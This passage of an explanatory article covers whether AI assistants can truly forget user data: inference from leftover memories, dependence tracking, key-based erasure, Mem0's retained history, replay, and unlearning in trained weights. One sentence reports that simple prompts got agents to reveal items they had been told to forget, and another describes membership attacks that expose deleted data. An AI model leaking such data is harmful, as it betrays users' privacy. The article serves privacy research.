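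Let $D$ be the messages that state the secret, $\mathcal{S}$ the collection of minimal combinations, and $X$ everything the system deletes. MemCut counts the secret as forgotten when

$$D \subseteq X \quad\text{and}\quad X \cap S \neq \emptyset \;\text{ for every } S \in \mathcal{S}$$

The system has to delete every direct statement and at least one message from each combination. For the woman, the combinations are {appointment, list} and {appointment, email}, so the system can break them by deleting either the appointment or both the list and the email. Most of the evidence can usually stay. In MemCut, breaking every combination takes three deletions on average and at most five, in addition to deleting the direct statement.

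### What remains and what the assistant can find

Zhang and colleagues tried three levels of deletion on five memory designs, each with four language models. The lightest deleted only the direct statement of the secret. The next also searched for the 20 messages most similar to the user's request and deleted the top ten. The strongest let a language model choose which ten of the 20 to delete. Deleting ten messages is enough to remove any of the secrets if they are the right ten.

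The researchers then measured recovery in two ways. Native recovery is the share of secrets that the model gets right when it uses the assistant's own search. Residual recovery is the share that the same model gets right when they give it every surviving record that came from the direct statement or the evidence. Both measures use multiple-choice questions with four options and a chance to decline. An answer counts only if the model gets it right with the options in either order. Without any memory, the model answered none correctly.

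The table shows results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with the simplest memory design, which stores every message unchanged and fetches individual messages similar to the question.

| | Native recovery | Residual recovery | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 95.0% | 100.0% | 5.0% |
| Direct statement deleted | 59.9% | 98.2% | 39.1% |
| Ten more deleted by search rank | 22.6% | 60.1% | 62.4% |
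| Ten more chosen by a model | 10.3% | 44.3% | 76.7% |

The hidden share is the part of residual recovery that the assistant's own search misses. After the strongest clean-up it is

$$\frac{44.3 - 10.3}{44.3} = 76.7\%$$

When asked about the 456 secrets, this assistant got only 47 right. Someone who tested it this way would conclude that about 90% of the secrets were gone, but the surviving records still implied 202 of them.

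The hidden share rose as the clean-up became more thorough because the clean-up and the questions used the same search method. Evidence that the search ranks low tends to escape deletion and then also stays out of the answers. It could reappear if the company improved its search or a user phrased a question differently.

Across all designs and models, the strongest clean-up left between 39% and 76% of secrets recoverable from the surviving records. These figures measure what can be inferred from the records, not what an ordinary user would see. The researchers gave the model the relevant records, which an intruder would have to find among thousands. The questions were also multiple choice, which made them easier than open questions.

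### Why the clean-up misses the evidence

In one of the MemCut scenarios, a user asks the assistant to forget that the consultancy their company hired belongs to the finance chief's wife. The assistant can infer this from four links: the company hired Arden Advisory, Nina Shah owns it, Nina is married to Ravi Shah, and Ravi is the finance chief. Two messages support each link, so to prevent the inference, the assistant has to delete both messages for at least one link.

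The request shares few words with those messages. The search ranked the seven evidence messages 3rd, 14th, 22nd, 36th, 45th, 53rd and 141st, mixed in with similar but irrelevant messages, such as a booking at the Arden Hotel. There are seven messages, not eight, because one supports two links. The first 20 results included only two of them, about different links. The model deleted both and used its other deletions on messages that didn't matter, so the secret could still be inferred from the rest. When it had 50 results, it deleted both messages about the marriage, which broke the chain of inference.

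Choosing what to delete from a larger set of search results generally worked better than deleting more messages. On 144 of the secrets, with the same memory design and DeepSeek, deleting all 20 results instead of ten lowered residual recovery only from 52.1% to 50.7%, and it removed about ten more unrelated messages per secret. Choosing ten from 60 results lowered it to 39.6%. Secrets that depend on chains of people and firms were the hardest to remove. On the full set of secrets, 72.8% of these remained recoverable after the strongest clean-up, compared with 16.7% of secrets that depend on combining values, such as several payments that add up to a debt.

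Nobody knows how often real conversations contain such trails. Zhang and colleagues wrote the evidence to imply each secret, which is why almost every secret survived when they deleted only the direct statement. *MemLeak* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) used invented profiles of 20 facts each and found much lower rates. In systems that actually deleted the entries, direct questions recovered under 1% of the deleted facts. But when a model received the user's remaining facts, it correctly inferred the missing one for 18.3% of 300 facts. It inferred 12.0% when given only the photos attached to other facts, and none when given no information about the user.

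One of the study's invented users deleted a preference for diving in warm tropical water, but the model inferred it from photos of a dive watch, a coral reef and a tropical coastline. Almost half of the facts that photos revealed couldn't be inferred from the remaining text, so a user who read every entry on her memory page would have missed them.

### Silence doesn't prove deletion

An assistant can store a fact and still fail to give it. In MemCut, this usually happens because the search doesn't fetch the right records. But Qwen2.5-7B gave the code in fewer than 60% of cases even when its input contained the whole code.

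A system may also suppress a fact without deleting it. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) call this behavioural suppression and warn that a refusal doesn't show that the fact was removed. In Wang and Zhang's tests, a system that suppressed facts in its answers without deleting any revealed them in only 17.0% of replies to direct questions, so a user who asked once would most likely have concluded that the deletion had worked.

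The opposite mistake is to credit a system with forgetting something it never stored. To avoid this, Xie and colleagues rerun every conversation without the request to forget, and they give the system no credit if it can't recall the fact in that version either.

A scoring error can hide a leak. The program that scored Saleh and colleagues' tests initially reported that Mistral and Phi-3 had revealed none of the codes, but on one set of 104 codes, 77 of Mistral's replies and 78 of Phi-3's contained the right one. The program looked for the answer in a different place from where the models had been asked to put it. When the researchers corrected the instructions, the scores rose to 72% for Mistral and 75% for Phi-3.

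A convincing test would therefore need a direct look at the stored records as well as a matched assistant that never held the fact.

### Should the records that imply a fact go too?

Suppose the woman tells her assistant to forget that she has had depression. The appointment with Dr Ruiz and the email that gives the doctor's specialty still imply it. Wang and Zhang would count the deletion as a failure if the assistant could reconstruct the fact from anything else it keeps about her. Their standard fits what she probably wants, because an assistant that can immediately infer her depression may keep treating her as someone with depression. She also can't be expected to foresee every combination of records that a model could use to infer it.

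Applying that standard automatically, though, could delete information she needs, such as the appointment. When Wang and Zhang had a model look for photos that might reveal deleted facts, it flagged 21% of the remaining photos for removal, which reduced recovery from photos from 12.0% to 2.0%. In MemCut, more than half of the extra messages that the strongest clean-up deleted weren't evidence for the secret.

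*Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) describes a more limited goal. It distinguishes between logical deletion, which removes a value from search results, physical deletion, which erases it from storage, and semantic deletion, which limits what anyone can infer afterwards. In the paper's example, a company deletes one employee's salary band, but her job level still reveals it because everyone at that level is in the same band. The company could have inferred her band before storing it. One reasonable target is therefore to remove whatever information storing the value added and leave what the other records already implied.

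For the woman, that means deleting "User wants less stressful work" if the system wrote it from the March chat. The appointment and the email could stay, because they would have been there even if she had never mentioned her depression. By this standard, MemCut requires more than undoing a disclosure, because its evidence exists independently of the message that states the secret.

The right standard depends on what she asks for. "Delete this chat" is a request to undo a disclosure, and it should cover everything the system wrote from that chat. "Forget that I've had depression" is about the fact itself. Leaving the email and the appointment in place without telling her would be misleading, but deleting them without asking would also be a poor default. It would be better to show her the records that still point to depression and let her choose. She could delete the appointment, or keep it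 and delete both records of Dr Ruiz's specialty. MemCut suggests that such choices could be short, since three well-chosen deletions are enough on average, but current systems often can't find them.

Deleting extra records can also reveal the secret. Suppose that, in Chakraborty and colleagues' example, team and job title predict salary only for the higher bands. If the company deletes an employee's team and title to block that inference, anyone who sees the gaps can guess that she was in a higher band. Similarly, if an employer compared two exports of the woman's memory and saw that every mention of Dr Ruiz was gone but her dentist and optician were still there, the employer would have a good idea of what she wanted to hide.

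## Can deletion from memory be made complete?

A memory system can remove a fact almost completely from its own store if it records what the model could see each time it wrote something. In one test, such a system left none of 71 deleted secrets recoverable, even by someone with every file and every current key, compared with 70 after ordinary deletion. But deleting one message can erase a large part of the assistant's memory, unless the designers limit how much text goes into each summary. The system also cannot recall an email that the assistant has already sent.

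### Three demonstrations

In August 2026 Ohrimenko tried to remove single facts from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. After a user told ChatGPT a fact and then asked it to forget, the fact came up again in the next exchange. Deletion also failed in the Copilot test described earlier, because the fact was still in the chat history.

Gemini offers finer control, because a user can delete individual messages from a conversation. In one test, a user said they lived in Paris, then asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums. The user then deleted both exchanges that named the city. The remaining replies included a warning against swimming in the Seine and a list of museums that began with the Louvre. When the user asked for a job application paragraph that included a preferred city, Gemini named Paris. The user was outside France and had told Gemini to rely only on the chat, so Gemini almost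 certainly inferred the city from the remaining replies.

These are single demonstrations, so they can't show how often such failures happen. But the Gemini case shows why careful deletion by hand can fail. The user removed every message that stated the fact but missed replies that Gemini had written because of it.

### Everything written with the message in view

Ohrimenko's remedy is to delete a message together with its dependence set. The set contains the message itself, every reply the model wrote with that message in view, every reply it wrote with one of those replies in view, and so on until the chain ends. If $\text{context}(m')$ stands for the messages in the model's input when it wrote reply $m'$, then

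$$\text{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \;\cup \bigcup_{m' \,:\, m \,\in\, \text{context}(m')} \text{Dep}(m')$$

Suppose the woman in the running example has exchanged eight messages with her assistant, and the odd-numbered ones are hers. In message 1 she says she is leaving her job because of depression and asks for a resignation letter. In message 3 she asks for a recipe without nuts. In message 5 she asks what kind of job to look for, and in message 7 how to prepare for an interview. For each reply, the assistant picks a few earlier messages to include in its context.

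| Reply | Content | Messages in view | In the dependence set of message 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The resignation letter | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | A recipe | 3 | No |
| 6 | Suggestions of part-time work in small teams | 1, 5 | Yes |
| 8 | Interview advice, including a question about workload | 6, 7 | Yes, through reply 6 |

The model could see message 1 when it wrote replies 2 and 6. Nothing later drew on reply 2, but the model could see reply 6 when it wrote reply 8. So $\text{Dep}(6) = \{6, 8\}$ and $\text{Dep}(1) = \{1, 2, 6, 8\}$. Deleting message 1 completely therefore requires deleting reply 8, even though the model wrote that reply without seeing message 1 and the reply may never mention depression.

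The rule deliberately covers every reply the message could have influenced, because nobody can easily tell which ones it did. Reply 8, for example, might have recommended asking about workload even without the message.

It also leaves her own messages out of the set, because the system has no record of what she had in mind when she wrote them. If message 7 had mentioned that she was coming off antidepressants, the message would survive the deletion. Ohrimenko acknowledges this problem with the example of a user who lives in Paris and separately mentions running beside the Seine.

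### Showing the model less

Most assistants generate each reply from the whole current conversation. In the example, the recipe would depend on message 1 as well, so deleting that message would mean deleting every reply. Using only the latest exchange wouldn't help, because each reply would still depend on the one before it, all the way back to message 1.

Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, avoids these long chains by choosing which stored messages the model receives. For each new question, it searches the stored messages, passes on at most five that are reasonably similar to the question, and records which ones it passed on. When the user deletes a message, DeLLM follows those records forward and removes everything in the dependence set.

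Ohrimenko tested DeLLM on 100 invented people with ten personal facts each, and on a set of facts about invented authors. The table shows how often the model could still answer questions about facts the user had asked it to remove. The ordinary assistant had the whole conversation in its context and was instructed to remove anything the user asked it to.

| | Ordinary assistant, after the request | DeLLM, before deletion | DeLLM, after deletion | Never told the facts |
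|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal facts, GPT-4.1 nano | 96% | 100% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Personal facts, GPT-5 nano | 98.5% | 100% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Author facts, GPT-4.1 nano | 70% | 95% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Author facts, GPT-5 nano | 95% | 92.5% | 37.5% | 35% |

A model that had never received the author facts (last column) still guessed about a third of the answers correctly, so DeLLM's scores of 27.5% and 37.5% don't indicate leftover information. DeLLM exceeded the guessing rate by at most one answer out of 40. The ordinary assistant with GPT-5 nano improved on the author facts after the deletion requests, from 89% to 95%, possibly because each request repeated the fact it was meant to remove.

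Deletion didn't harm DeLLM's answers about the facts that the user kept. However, using only part of the history can make its answers less accurate. On 100 longer conversations between people, DeLLM answered 79% of questions correctly with GPT-4.1 nano, against 84% when the same model was given the full history. On the author facts, which make for a much longer history, DeLLM got 89% right, against 68% for the model with the full history. DeLLM might handle follow-up requests poorly, which these tests don't cover, because a request like "make it shorter" doesn't resemble the letter it refers to.

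Ohrimenko used 20 of the invented people to test whether a system could skip the record-keeping and delete every message that resembles the request. Forgetting as thoroughly as DeLLM required a search so broad that accuracy on the facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100% to 25.8%. With a narrower search, accuracy on those facts was 86%, but the model could still answer 9% of the questions about deleted facts.

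These results are good, but the test requests identified exactly which message to delete, and real ones often won't. Ohrimenko also scored only answers to direct questions, so the tests would miss an assistant that had stopped stating a fact but still acted on it. Ohrimenko's definition of deletion concerns only a message's influence on later answers, so DeLLM can meet it by marking the message as unavailable to the model, without erasing it from the disk.

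### Making the descendants unreadable

LinEra, which Ameur and colleagues released in November 2026, deals with the records using encryption, which scrambles text so that only someone with the right key can read it. Giving each record its own key, as described earlier, doesn't help if a summary repeats the deleted text.

In LinEra, each message from the user has a key. When the model writes a memory, LinEra computes that memory's key from the keys of everything the model had in view, plus a value unique to the new memory. A profile entry that draws on that memory gets a key computed from the memory's key, and so on. LinEra recomputes these keys from one small master secret when it needs them, rather than storing them on disk.

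LinEra forgets the March message by altering the master secret so that it can no longer produce that message's key. Without that key, nobody can compute the keys for the summary or for the profile entry written from the summary. LinEra doesn't have to find the copies, because a scrambled summary in last month's backup becomes unreadable at the same moment as the one in the live database.

Ameur and colleagues tested this on the 71 planted secrets from their larger run, in which the 7-billion-parameter model wrote the memories. They assumed an attacker with every file and the current keys. The attacker could recover 70 of the secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each object had a separate key, and none with LinEra. "Recover" is a broad term here, because the 67 include seven secrets for which the attacker could only read what the secret was about or pick it out from 100 candidates by comparing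 embeddings. The model had copied the other 60 exactly into its memories.

Complete deletion requires a complete record of what the model had in view when it wrote each memory. Ameur and colleagues tried a smaller record, listing only the three items most similar to each new memory. When the model summarised whole sessions, the attacker could still learn the subject of 13 of the 71 secrets. Saleh and colleagues also reduced recovery to zero only with complete provenance. *Always-On Agents* points out that a system that has been summarising for months without such a record can't reconstruct it afterwards, which is a problem for existing assistants.

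The guarantee also holds only if nobody kept an old copy of the master secret. If a company's nightly backup included it, restoring that backup would make the deleted memories readable again. Ameur and colleagues suggest keeping the secret in dedicated security hardware, but the woman couldn't check whether the company had done so.

### What Mem0 keeps after a deletion

Developers can add memory to their assistants with Mem0, an open-source program. Its documentation page *Remove Memories Safely* states that deletion "Satisfies user erasure (GDPR/CCPA)", referring to European and Californian privacy law. The page's instructions for verifying a deletion are to search again or to check the dashboard or logs.

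Ameur and colleagues gave Mem0 six messages, two of which contained secrets such as a door code, and Mem0 wrote 11 memories. The researchers searched for memories about each secret and deleted the three they found. No live memory then mentioned a secret, so a developer who followed the documentation and searched again would have concluded that the secrets were gone. But all three secrets remained in Mem0's history database, which keeps the text of deleted memories by design, and in the file behind its search index. In a 60-message run, six secrets remained in the history database after 20 deletions.

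Like the other traces in raw files, this record survives deletion but does not influence the assistant. Ameur and colleagues tested version 2.2.1, which was still the newest in Mem0's release notes in late November 2026. They ran it on their own machine, so the result may not hold for Mem0's hosted service.

Anthropic's memory service for developers, which is separate from the memory in the Claude app, also keeps old versions, but Anthropic discloses this in its documentation. According to Anthropic's *Delete a Memory*, deleting a memory leaves its earlier versions in place for at least a set period. A developer can blank the text of a version with a separate redaction step, described in Anthropic's *Versions de mémoire*. Keeping versions is useful because a developer can find out when a false memory appeared and what the memory contained before. But a developer who wants to honour a user's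 deletion has to know that redaction is a separate step.

### How much one deletion takes with it

The strict rule removes every memory that had a forgotten message in view, including memories that have nothing to do with the fact. The loss is easy to estimate. Suppose a user forgets a share $p$ of her messages, chosen at random, and a memory drew on $f$ messages, directly or through earlier memories. Each of those messages survives with probability $1 - p$, and the memory survives only if all of them do:

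$$P(\text{memory survives}) \approx (1-p)^f$$

If a user deletes 1% of her messages, about 4% of the memories that drew on four messages disappear ($1 - 0.99^4 \approx 0.04$), as do about 73% of those that drew on 130 messages ($1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$).

A memory can easily draw on that many messages. One setup that Ameur and colleagues tested summarises each session as a whole, using three earlier memories as context. Those memories drew on earlier ones in turn, so the number of messages behind each memory grows quickly. In a run with a smaller model, forgetting a single message erased 58 memories on average, out of roughly 190 per conversation.

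The other setup extracts facts from four messages at a time, without access to earlier memories. The table compares the two setups when both use the 7-billion-parameter model. The answer score measures, from 0 to 100, how closely the words of the assistant's answers match those of the correct answers. It counts only questions whose evidence the user didn't delete.

| | Whole sessions | Four messages at a time |
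|---|---|---|
| Messages behind each memory, on average | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Memories lost, 1% of messages forgotten | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Memories lost, 10% forgotten | 99.6% | 32.7% |
| Answer score, nothing forgotten | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score, 1% forgotten | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer score, 1% forgotten, after rebuilding | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| Answer score, 10% forgotten | 2.0 | 26.6 |
| Answer score, 10% forgotten, after rebuilding | 27.3 | 31.9 |

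The formula gives a loss of 84% for a memory with 181.5 messages behind it. The measured loss is lower because the number of messages varies widely between memories, and those with few messages are much more likely to survive. Applying the formula to each memory separately and averaging gives 77.2%, close to the measured 73.0%.

Real deletions wouldn't be random. If the woman removes everything about her depression, most of those messages are probably in a few conversations and contributed to the same memories, so she would lose less than the formula predicts.

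Small windows look like the better design here, since they lose far less and produce better answers even before any deletion. But with small windows the model copied 68 of the 71 secrets exactly into memories, compared with 60 with whole sessions. A developer who adopted small windows without also tracking where each memory came from would make ordinary deletion slightly more likely to leave a secret behind.

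Existing software is far from being able to delete a message completely without losing most other memories. Mem0, for example, gives the model the last ten messages each time it extracts facts, so a memory can depend on any of them. When Ameur and colleagues connected LinEra to Mem0 and used it to delete the two messages that contained secrets, only one of the 11 memories survived. In a longer test, only three of 130 did.

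### Rebuilding from what remains

Most of this loss is avoidable, because the lost memories also drew on messages that the user wanted to keep, and the model can rewrite the memories from those messages. As the table shows, rebuilding returned answer scores to their earlier level. For whole sessions with 1% forgotten, rebuilding meant summarising 169 sessions again, which took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. With small windows, the model had to redo only 57 short extracts.

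Rebuilding also brings the store closer to what the user presumably wants. If the woman had never mentioned her depression, her assistant would still have given her interview advice. Deleting reply 8 removes the influence of message 1, but it also removes the advice. Rebuilding replaces reply 8 with a new one written from message 7 and whatever else survives.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first takes every affected item out of use, then rebuilds what it can, and returns an item to use only after checking it. This order matters because the assistant might otherwise answer from an old summary while its replacement was still being prepared. In the paper's tests of six existing memory systems, including Mem0, 70% to 94% of affected items stayed in use after a deletion, a correction or a change to a tool.

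Their rebuilding results are much less encouraging than LinEra's. After deletions, even the most thorough attempt restored only 24.6% of the items it might have rebuilt on one set of tasks, and 5.5% on another. The kind of item probably explains the difference, since a summary of forty messages can be rebuilt without one of them, but a stored answer computed from a deleted record usually can't be.

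Rebuilding also requires the original messages. If the woman has already deleted most of her old chats and kept only the memories, the system can't rebuild the memories that came from those chats.

*Stashbird* (2026) describes a system that loses less information because it deletes a fact only when no other conversation supports it. The system also takes summaries of related facts out of search until the model has rewritten them. If the woman said again in June that she wanted less stressful work, the system would keep that fact after the March chat was deleted, which seems right, since she repeated it.

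### Replaying history without the deleted item

The most exact method is to go back to the moment just before the fact arrived and run the assistant forward again without it. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, apply this to agents that work through long tasks and accumulate summaries, plans and stored calculations along the way. If a session has $T$ steps and the item arrived at step $\tau$, the replay takes

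$$T - \tau + 1$$

steps. An address that arrived at step 90 of 100 takes 11 steps to remove, and one that arrived at step 5 takes 96. The earlier steps need no work, since they were the same as they would have been without the item. Yao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no exact method of this kind can use fewer steps.

In their tests, after the item was deleted from memory during a session, the agent still revealed it in 86% to 100% of sessions, depending on the type of task, exactly as often as with no deletion. Telling the agent to forget the item also failed. At least one of six prompts got the agent to reveal it every time, and asking what it had been told to forget was often enough. After a replay, the agent revealed nothing and behaved like an agent restarted from the beginning without the item. The replay took about a ninth of the computation that a restart did.

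One of their experiments tested whether forgetting a record also removes its influence. The agent had to choose between two nearly equivalent providers after the user had ruled one out and then withdrawn the objection. An agent that had never received the objection avoided that provider 32% of the time. The table shows how often the agent avoided it after each kind of forgetting.

| | Avoided the provider | Mentioned the objection |
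|---|---|---|
| Memory entry deleted | 100% | 0% |
| Agent told to forget | 100% | 0% |
| Original message removed, agent's own notes kept | 80% | 0% |
| Replay without the objection | 32% | 0% |

All four methods would have passed a check of what the agent said, but only the replay changed what it did. Yao and colleagues ran just 30 scenarios, in two orders, on a model with 8 billion parameters, but the gap between 100% and 32% is far too large to be chance.

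Replay suits a single session better than a memory that has built up since March. By December the woman's assistant might have to rerun thousands of steps. It would also have to keep her later messages as they were, although some might have been different. If the assistant suggested part-time work because of her depression and she then asked which part-time jobs pay best, the replay would contain her question without the suggestion that prompted it. Replay also doesn't erase old files and backups, which would still need something like LinEra.

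### What stays out of reach

All these methods start from one message and trace what came from it. Any other message that states the fact has its own dependence set, which the woman has to delete as well. She also has to separately delete messages that only imply the fact, like the ones Zhang and colleagues planted, because the system didn't write them from the message she deleted. DeLLM could list everything it proposes to remove and ask her to confirm, as Ohrimenko suggests, which would at least give her a chance to notice anything missing.

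The system cannot control copies that have left it. If the assistant emailed information to a user's manager, the manager has a copy that can be read without any key. The system also has no control over files the user has downloaded.

Actions are even harder to undo. If an assistant applied for part-time jobs on a user's behalf in May, those employers already have her name, and the assistant may have missed the deadline for a senior post. Yao and colleagues exclude completed actions like these from their guarantee. During a replay, they only simulate such actions, so that the agent doesn't send the same application twice.

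Nor does destroying a key change the model's weights, if the company has already used the March chat for training.

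## Can conversations be removed from a trained model?

Nobody has found a way to remove a conversation from a trained model that is both exact and affordable. Retraining the model without the conversation works, but it costs far too much to repeat for every request. Cheaper methods adjust the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted material, but in many tests the material comes back when someone compresses the model or trains it a little further. If the woman in the running example wants to keep her March chat out of future models, she has to act before training starts.

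### Which chats the companies train on

OpenAI's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, which allows training on chats and memories, is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*. Anthropic makes users choose whether to allow training. Anthropic (2025) announced that existing Claude users had until 8 October 2025 to decide, and after that would have to choose before they could continue using Claude. Google's Keep Activity setting controls both training and whether Gemini chats stay in the user's history. In the Copilot app that Microsoft released on 18 August 2026, prompts, responses and files "aren't used to train foundation models", according to Microsoft. Users of the older app have to opt out of training.

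The companies differ most in how they treat chats that already exist when a user opts out. According to *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic stops using both stored and new chats in future training, and it doesn't train future models on chats the user has deleted. OpenAI promises only that new conversations will stay out of training, in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and gives no rule there for deleted chats. Its usual 30-day deletion would keep a chat out of later training, unless a training copy fell under the exception for chats already unlinked from the account.

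Anthropic also states that a user's data stays in training runs that have already begun and in models that have finished training. The same limit presumably applies to every company.

A user who has opted out of training can put a chat back in by rating an answer. If the woman gave her resignation letter a thumbs up, OpenAI could train on the entire March chat, including her reason for leaving. Feedback to Google includes the user's chats from the last 24 hours. Google also anonymises data from chats and uses it to improve its services, and no Gemini setting controls this. Anthropic may train safety models on conversations flagged by its safety systems, even if the user has opted out.

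Anthropic removes the link between a chat and the user's ID before training on it, according to the company's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. This protects the user, but the company then needs another way to find the training copy if she later deletes the chat. A separate identifier for the chat would be enough, though Anthropic doesn't explain its method.

### What would count as removal

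Let $D$ be all the training data, $D_f$ the part to forget and $D_r$ the rest. A training procedure $A$ turns data into weights, so the existing model has weights $\theta = A(D)$. An unlearning procedure $U$ then changes those weights. Xu and colleagues define exact unlearning by comparison with a model that never trained on $D_f$:

$$U(\theta, D_f) \;\overset{d}{=}\; A(D_r)$$

The symbol means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the data, so two runs on identical data produce different weights. Exact unlearning requires every possible set of weights to be as likely after unlearning as after retraining, so matching answers on a few hundred test prompts isn't enough.

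Deletion from stored memory can be tested by comparing the store with one that never held the fact. The equivalent test for weights compares the model with one retrained without the deleted conversations. Approximate unlearning aims to get close to that retrained model. Some approximate methods have a mathematical bound on how close they get, but the usual ones for language models have only test scores.

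### Retraining all or part of the model

Retraining from scratch on $D_r$ gives the right result by definition. Companies do something like this anyway when they build a new model from scratch. If the woman deletes her chat and the next model trains without it, the chat's influence ends when the company retires the old model. However, some of that influence could carry over if the new model starts from the old one's weights or trains on its answers.

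In 2021 Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to reduce the computation needed for retraining. The developer divides the data into, say, ten parts and trains a separate model on each, and the system combines their outputs to answer a question. If a user deletes a message, the developer has to retrain only the model trained on it. This takes about a tenth of the computation of full retraining, and the result is still exact.

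The saving shrinks quickly when requests arrive together. With $s$ parts and $k$ requests that fall at random, the expected number of parts to retrain is

$$s\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{s}\right)^k\right)$$

With ten parts and 20 requests, the developer would have to retrain about 8.8 parts on average, which is almost the whole system. The approach also works poorly for large language models, because each model is trained on only a tenth of the data and every answer requires running all ten.

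### Training a model away from a text

Most research on language models tries to avoid retraining by continuing to train the finished model with a different goal. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, write the usual goal as minimising

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_r)$$

The forget term is large when the model still reproduces the unwanted text. The retain term is large when the model has become worse at everything else, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. In gradient ascent, the simplest method, the forget term is the average log-probability that the model gives to the unwanted text. One round of training works like this:

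1. The software runs the model on a passage from $D_f$ and records the probability it gives to each actual next word.
2. For every weight, the software calculates which direction of change would make those words less likely. This set of directions comes from the gradient.
3. It does the same for a sample of $D_r$, looking for changes that keep the model's output there as it was.
4. It moves each weight a tiny distance in the combined direction, then starts again with another passage.

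Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. A passage can always become less likely, so the method can go on pushing until the model writes nonsense. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake by comparing the current model with the original. If $r$ is the logarithm of the passage's current probability divided by its original probability, the strength of each update is proportional to

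$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta r}}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. With $\beta = 1$, this is 0.5 at the start, when $r = 0$. Once the passage is a thousand times less likely than before, it is about 0.001, and the pushing has almost stopped.

Di Gennaro and colleagues' own method stops when the original next token (a word or piece of a word) no longer dominates the most likely alternatives at enough positions. They also prove a limit on how likely the model is to copy a passage. For example, if a passage has 20 tokens and the model gives the original token a probability of at most 0.5 at 18 of them, the chance of reproducing the whole passage from its opening is at most $0.5^{18}$, or one in 262,144. The proof doesn't cover paraphrases, but a paraphrase of a passage about a user's health reveals as much as the original.

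### Limiting one person's influence in advance

Differential privacy puts the limit into the training itself. Let $D'$ be the training data without one person's contribution. A training procedure $A$ is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$P(A(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(A(D') \in S) + \delta$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. The smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are, the less anyone's data can matter. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, a result that had a 1% chance without the woman's chats has at most a 2.7% chance with them. Developers usually achieve this by capping how far one person's data can move the weights at each step, then adding random noise large enough to hide what remains.

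Differential privacy, like exact unlearning, compares a model trained on a user's chats with one trained without them. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the two models are already close, so deleting the chats later would remove little. But Xu and colleagues point out that this limit on the chats' influence holds only under its assumptions, and that it doesn't fulfill a request to remove particular information.

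How well the limit protects someone depends heavily on what it applies to. If the limit of $\varepsilon = 1$ applies to each message and the woman wrote ten, the limit for all ten together is $\varepsilon = 10$. The factor $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, which is too large to give her useful protection. The noise also makes the model less accurate.

OpenAI takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, and Anthropic filters or obscures sensitive data. Both measures should help, but neither sets a numerical limit on how much one user's data can influence the model.

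### How to tell whether a model has forgotten

Some recent methods do very well on the standard tests, which are run right after unlearning. In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) locate the layers of a model that appear to store the target knowledge and alter how those layers represent it. They report near-complete removal, with losses in general performance of 3.1% on MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and Harry Potter books, and 1.7% on WMDP, which tests knowledge of hazardous subjects.

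A low score can also mean that the model has stopped giving an answer that its weights still hold. One way to look deeper is a membership test, in which an attacker tries to tell texts in $D_f$ from similar texts that were never in the training data. A score of 0.5 means the attacker is guessing. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, describe a measure that compares the attacker's score against the unlearned model with the score against a retrained one:

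$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{score}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{score}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

If the retrained model gives 0.5 and the unlearned one 0.7, the result is 0.4, and traces of the text remain. If the unlearned model gives 0.2, the result is −0.6, which is also bad because the model treats the forgotten texts as less familiar than text it has never seen. An attacker can use that to work out what someone asked to delete.

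Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, estimate how much each connection inside the model contributes to the unwanted answers before and after unlearning, and measure the change. A result near zero means that the original pathway is intact and something later in the model is blocking its output. This check is useful, but a high result needs careful interpretation, because the measure reached 1.14 when the researchers edited the pathway they had identified and still reached 0.74 when they edited a random one of the same size.

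### Changes too small to survive rounding

Developers often compress a finished model by rounding its weights, which is called quantisation, and this can undo unlearning. A 4-bit version allows only 16 values within each group of weights. It needs much less memory than the original model and usually answers almost as well.

For one 8-billion-weight model and a common 4-bit format, Sadhu and colleagues put the smallest gap between neighbouring values at about 0.00084. Gradient methods typically changed each weight by around 0.000001. Suppose a weight is 0.010000 and unlearning raises it to 0.010001. If the allowed values are multiples of 0.00084, then

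$$\frac{0.010000}{0.00084} \approx 11.905 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.010001}{0.00084} \approx 11.906$$

Both round to 12, so the compressed model stores 0.01008 either way. A change this small affects the stored value only if the weight lies next to a rounding boundary, as about one weight in 840 does.

Using larger steps would damage the rest of the model. If the developer tolerates a worsening of $b$ in the retain loss and changes $n$ weights whose average sensitivity is $F$, Sadhu and colleagues show that the typical change per weight can be at most

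$$\sqrt{\frac{2b}{nF}}$$

With $b = 0.02$, $F$ around 1 and all 8 billion weights changing, the limit is about 0.0000022, still 380 times smaller than the required 0.00084. The changes could be that large only if the developer altered fewer than about 57,000 weights.

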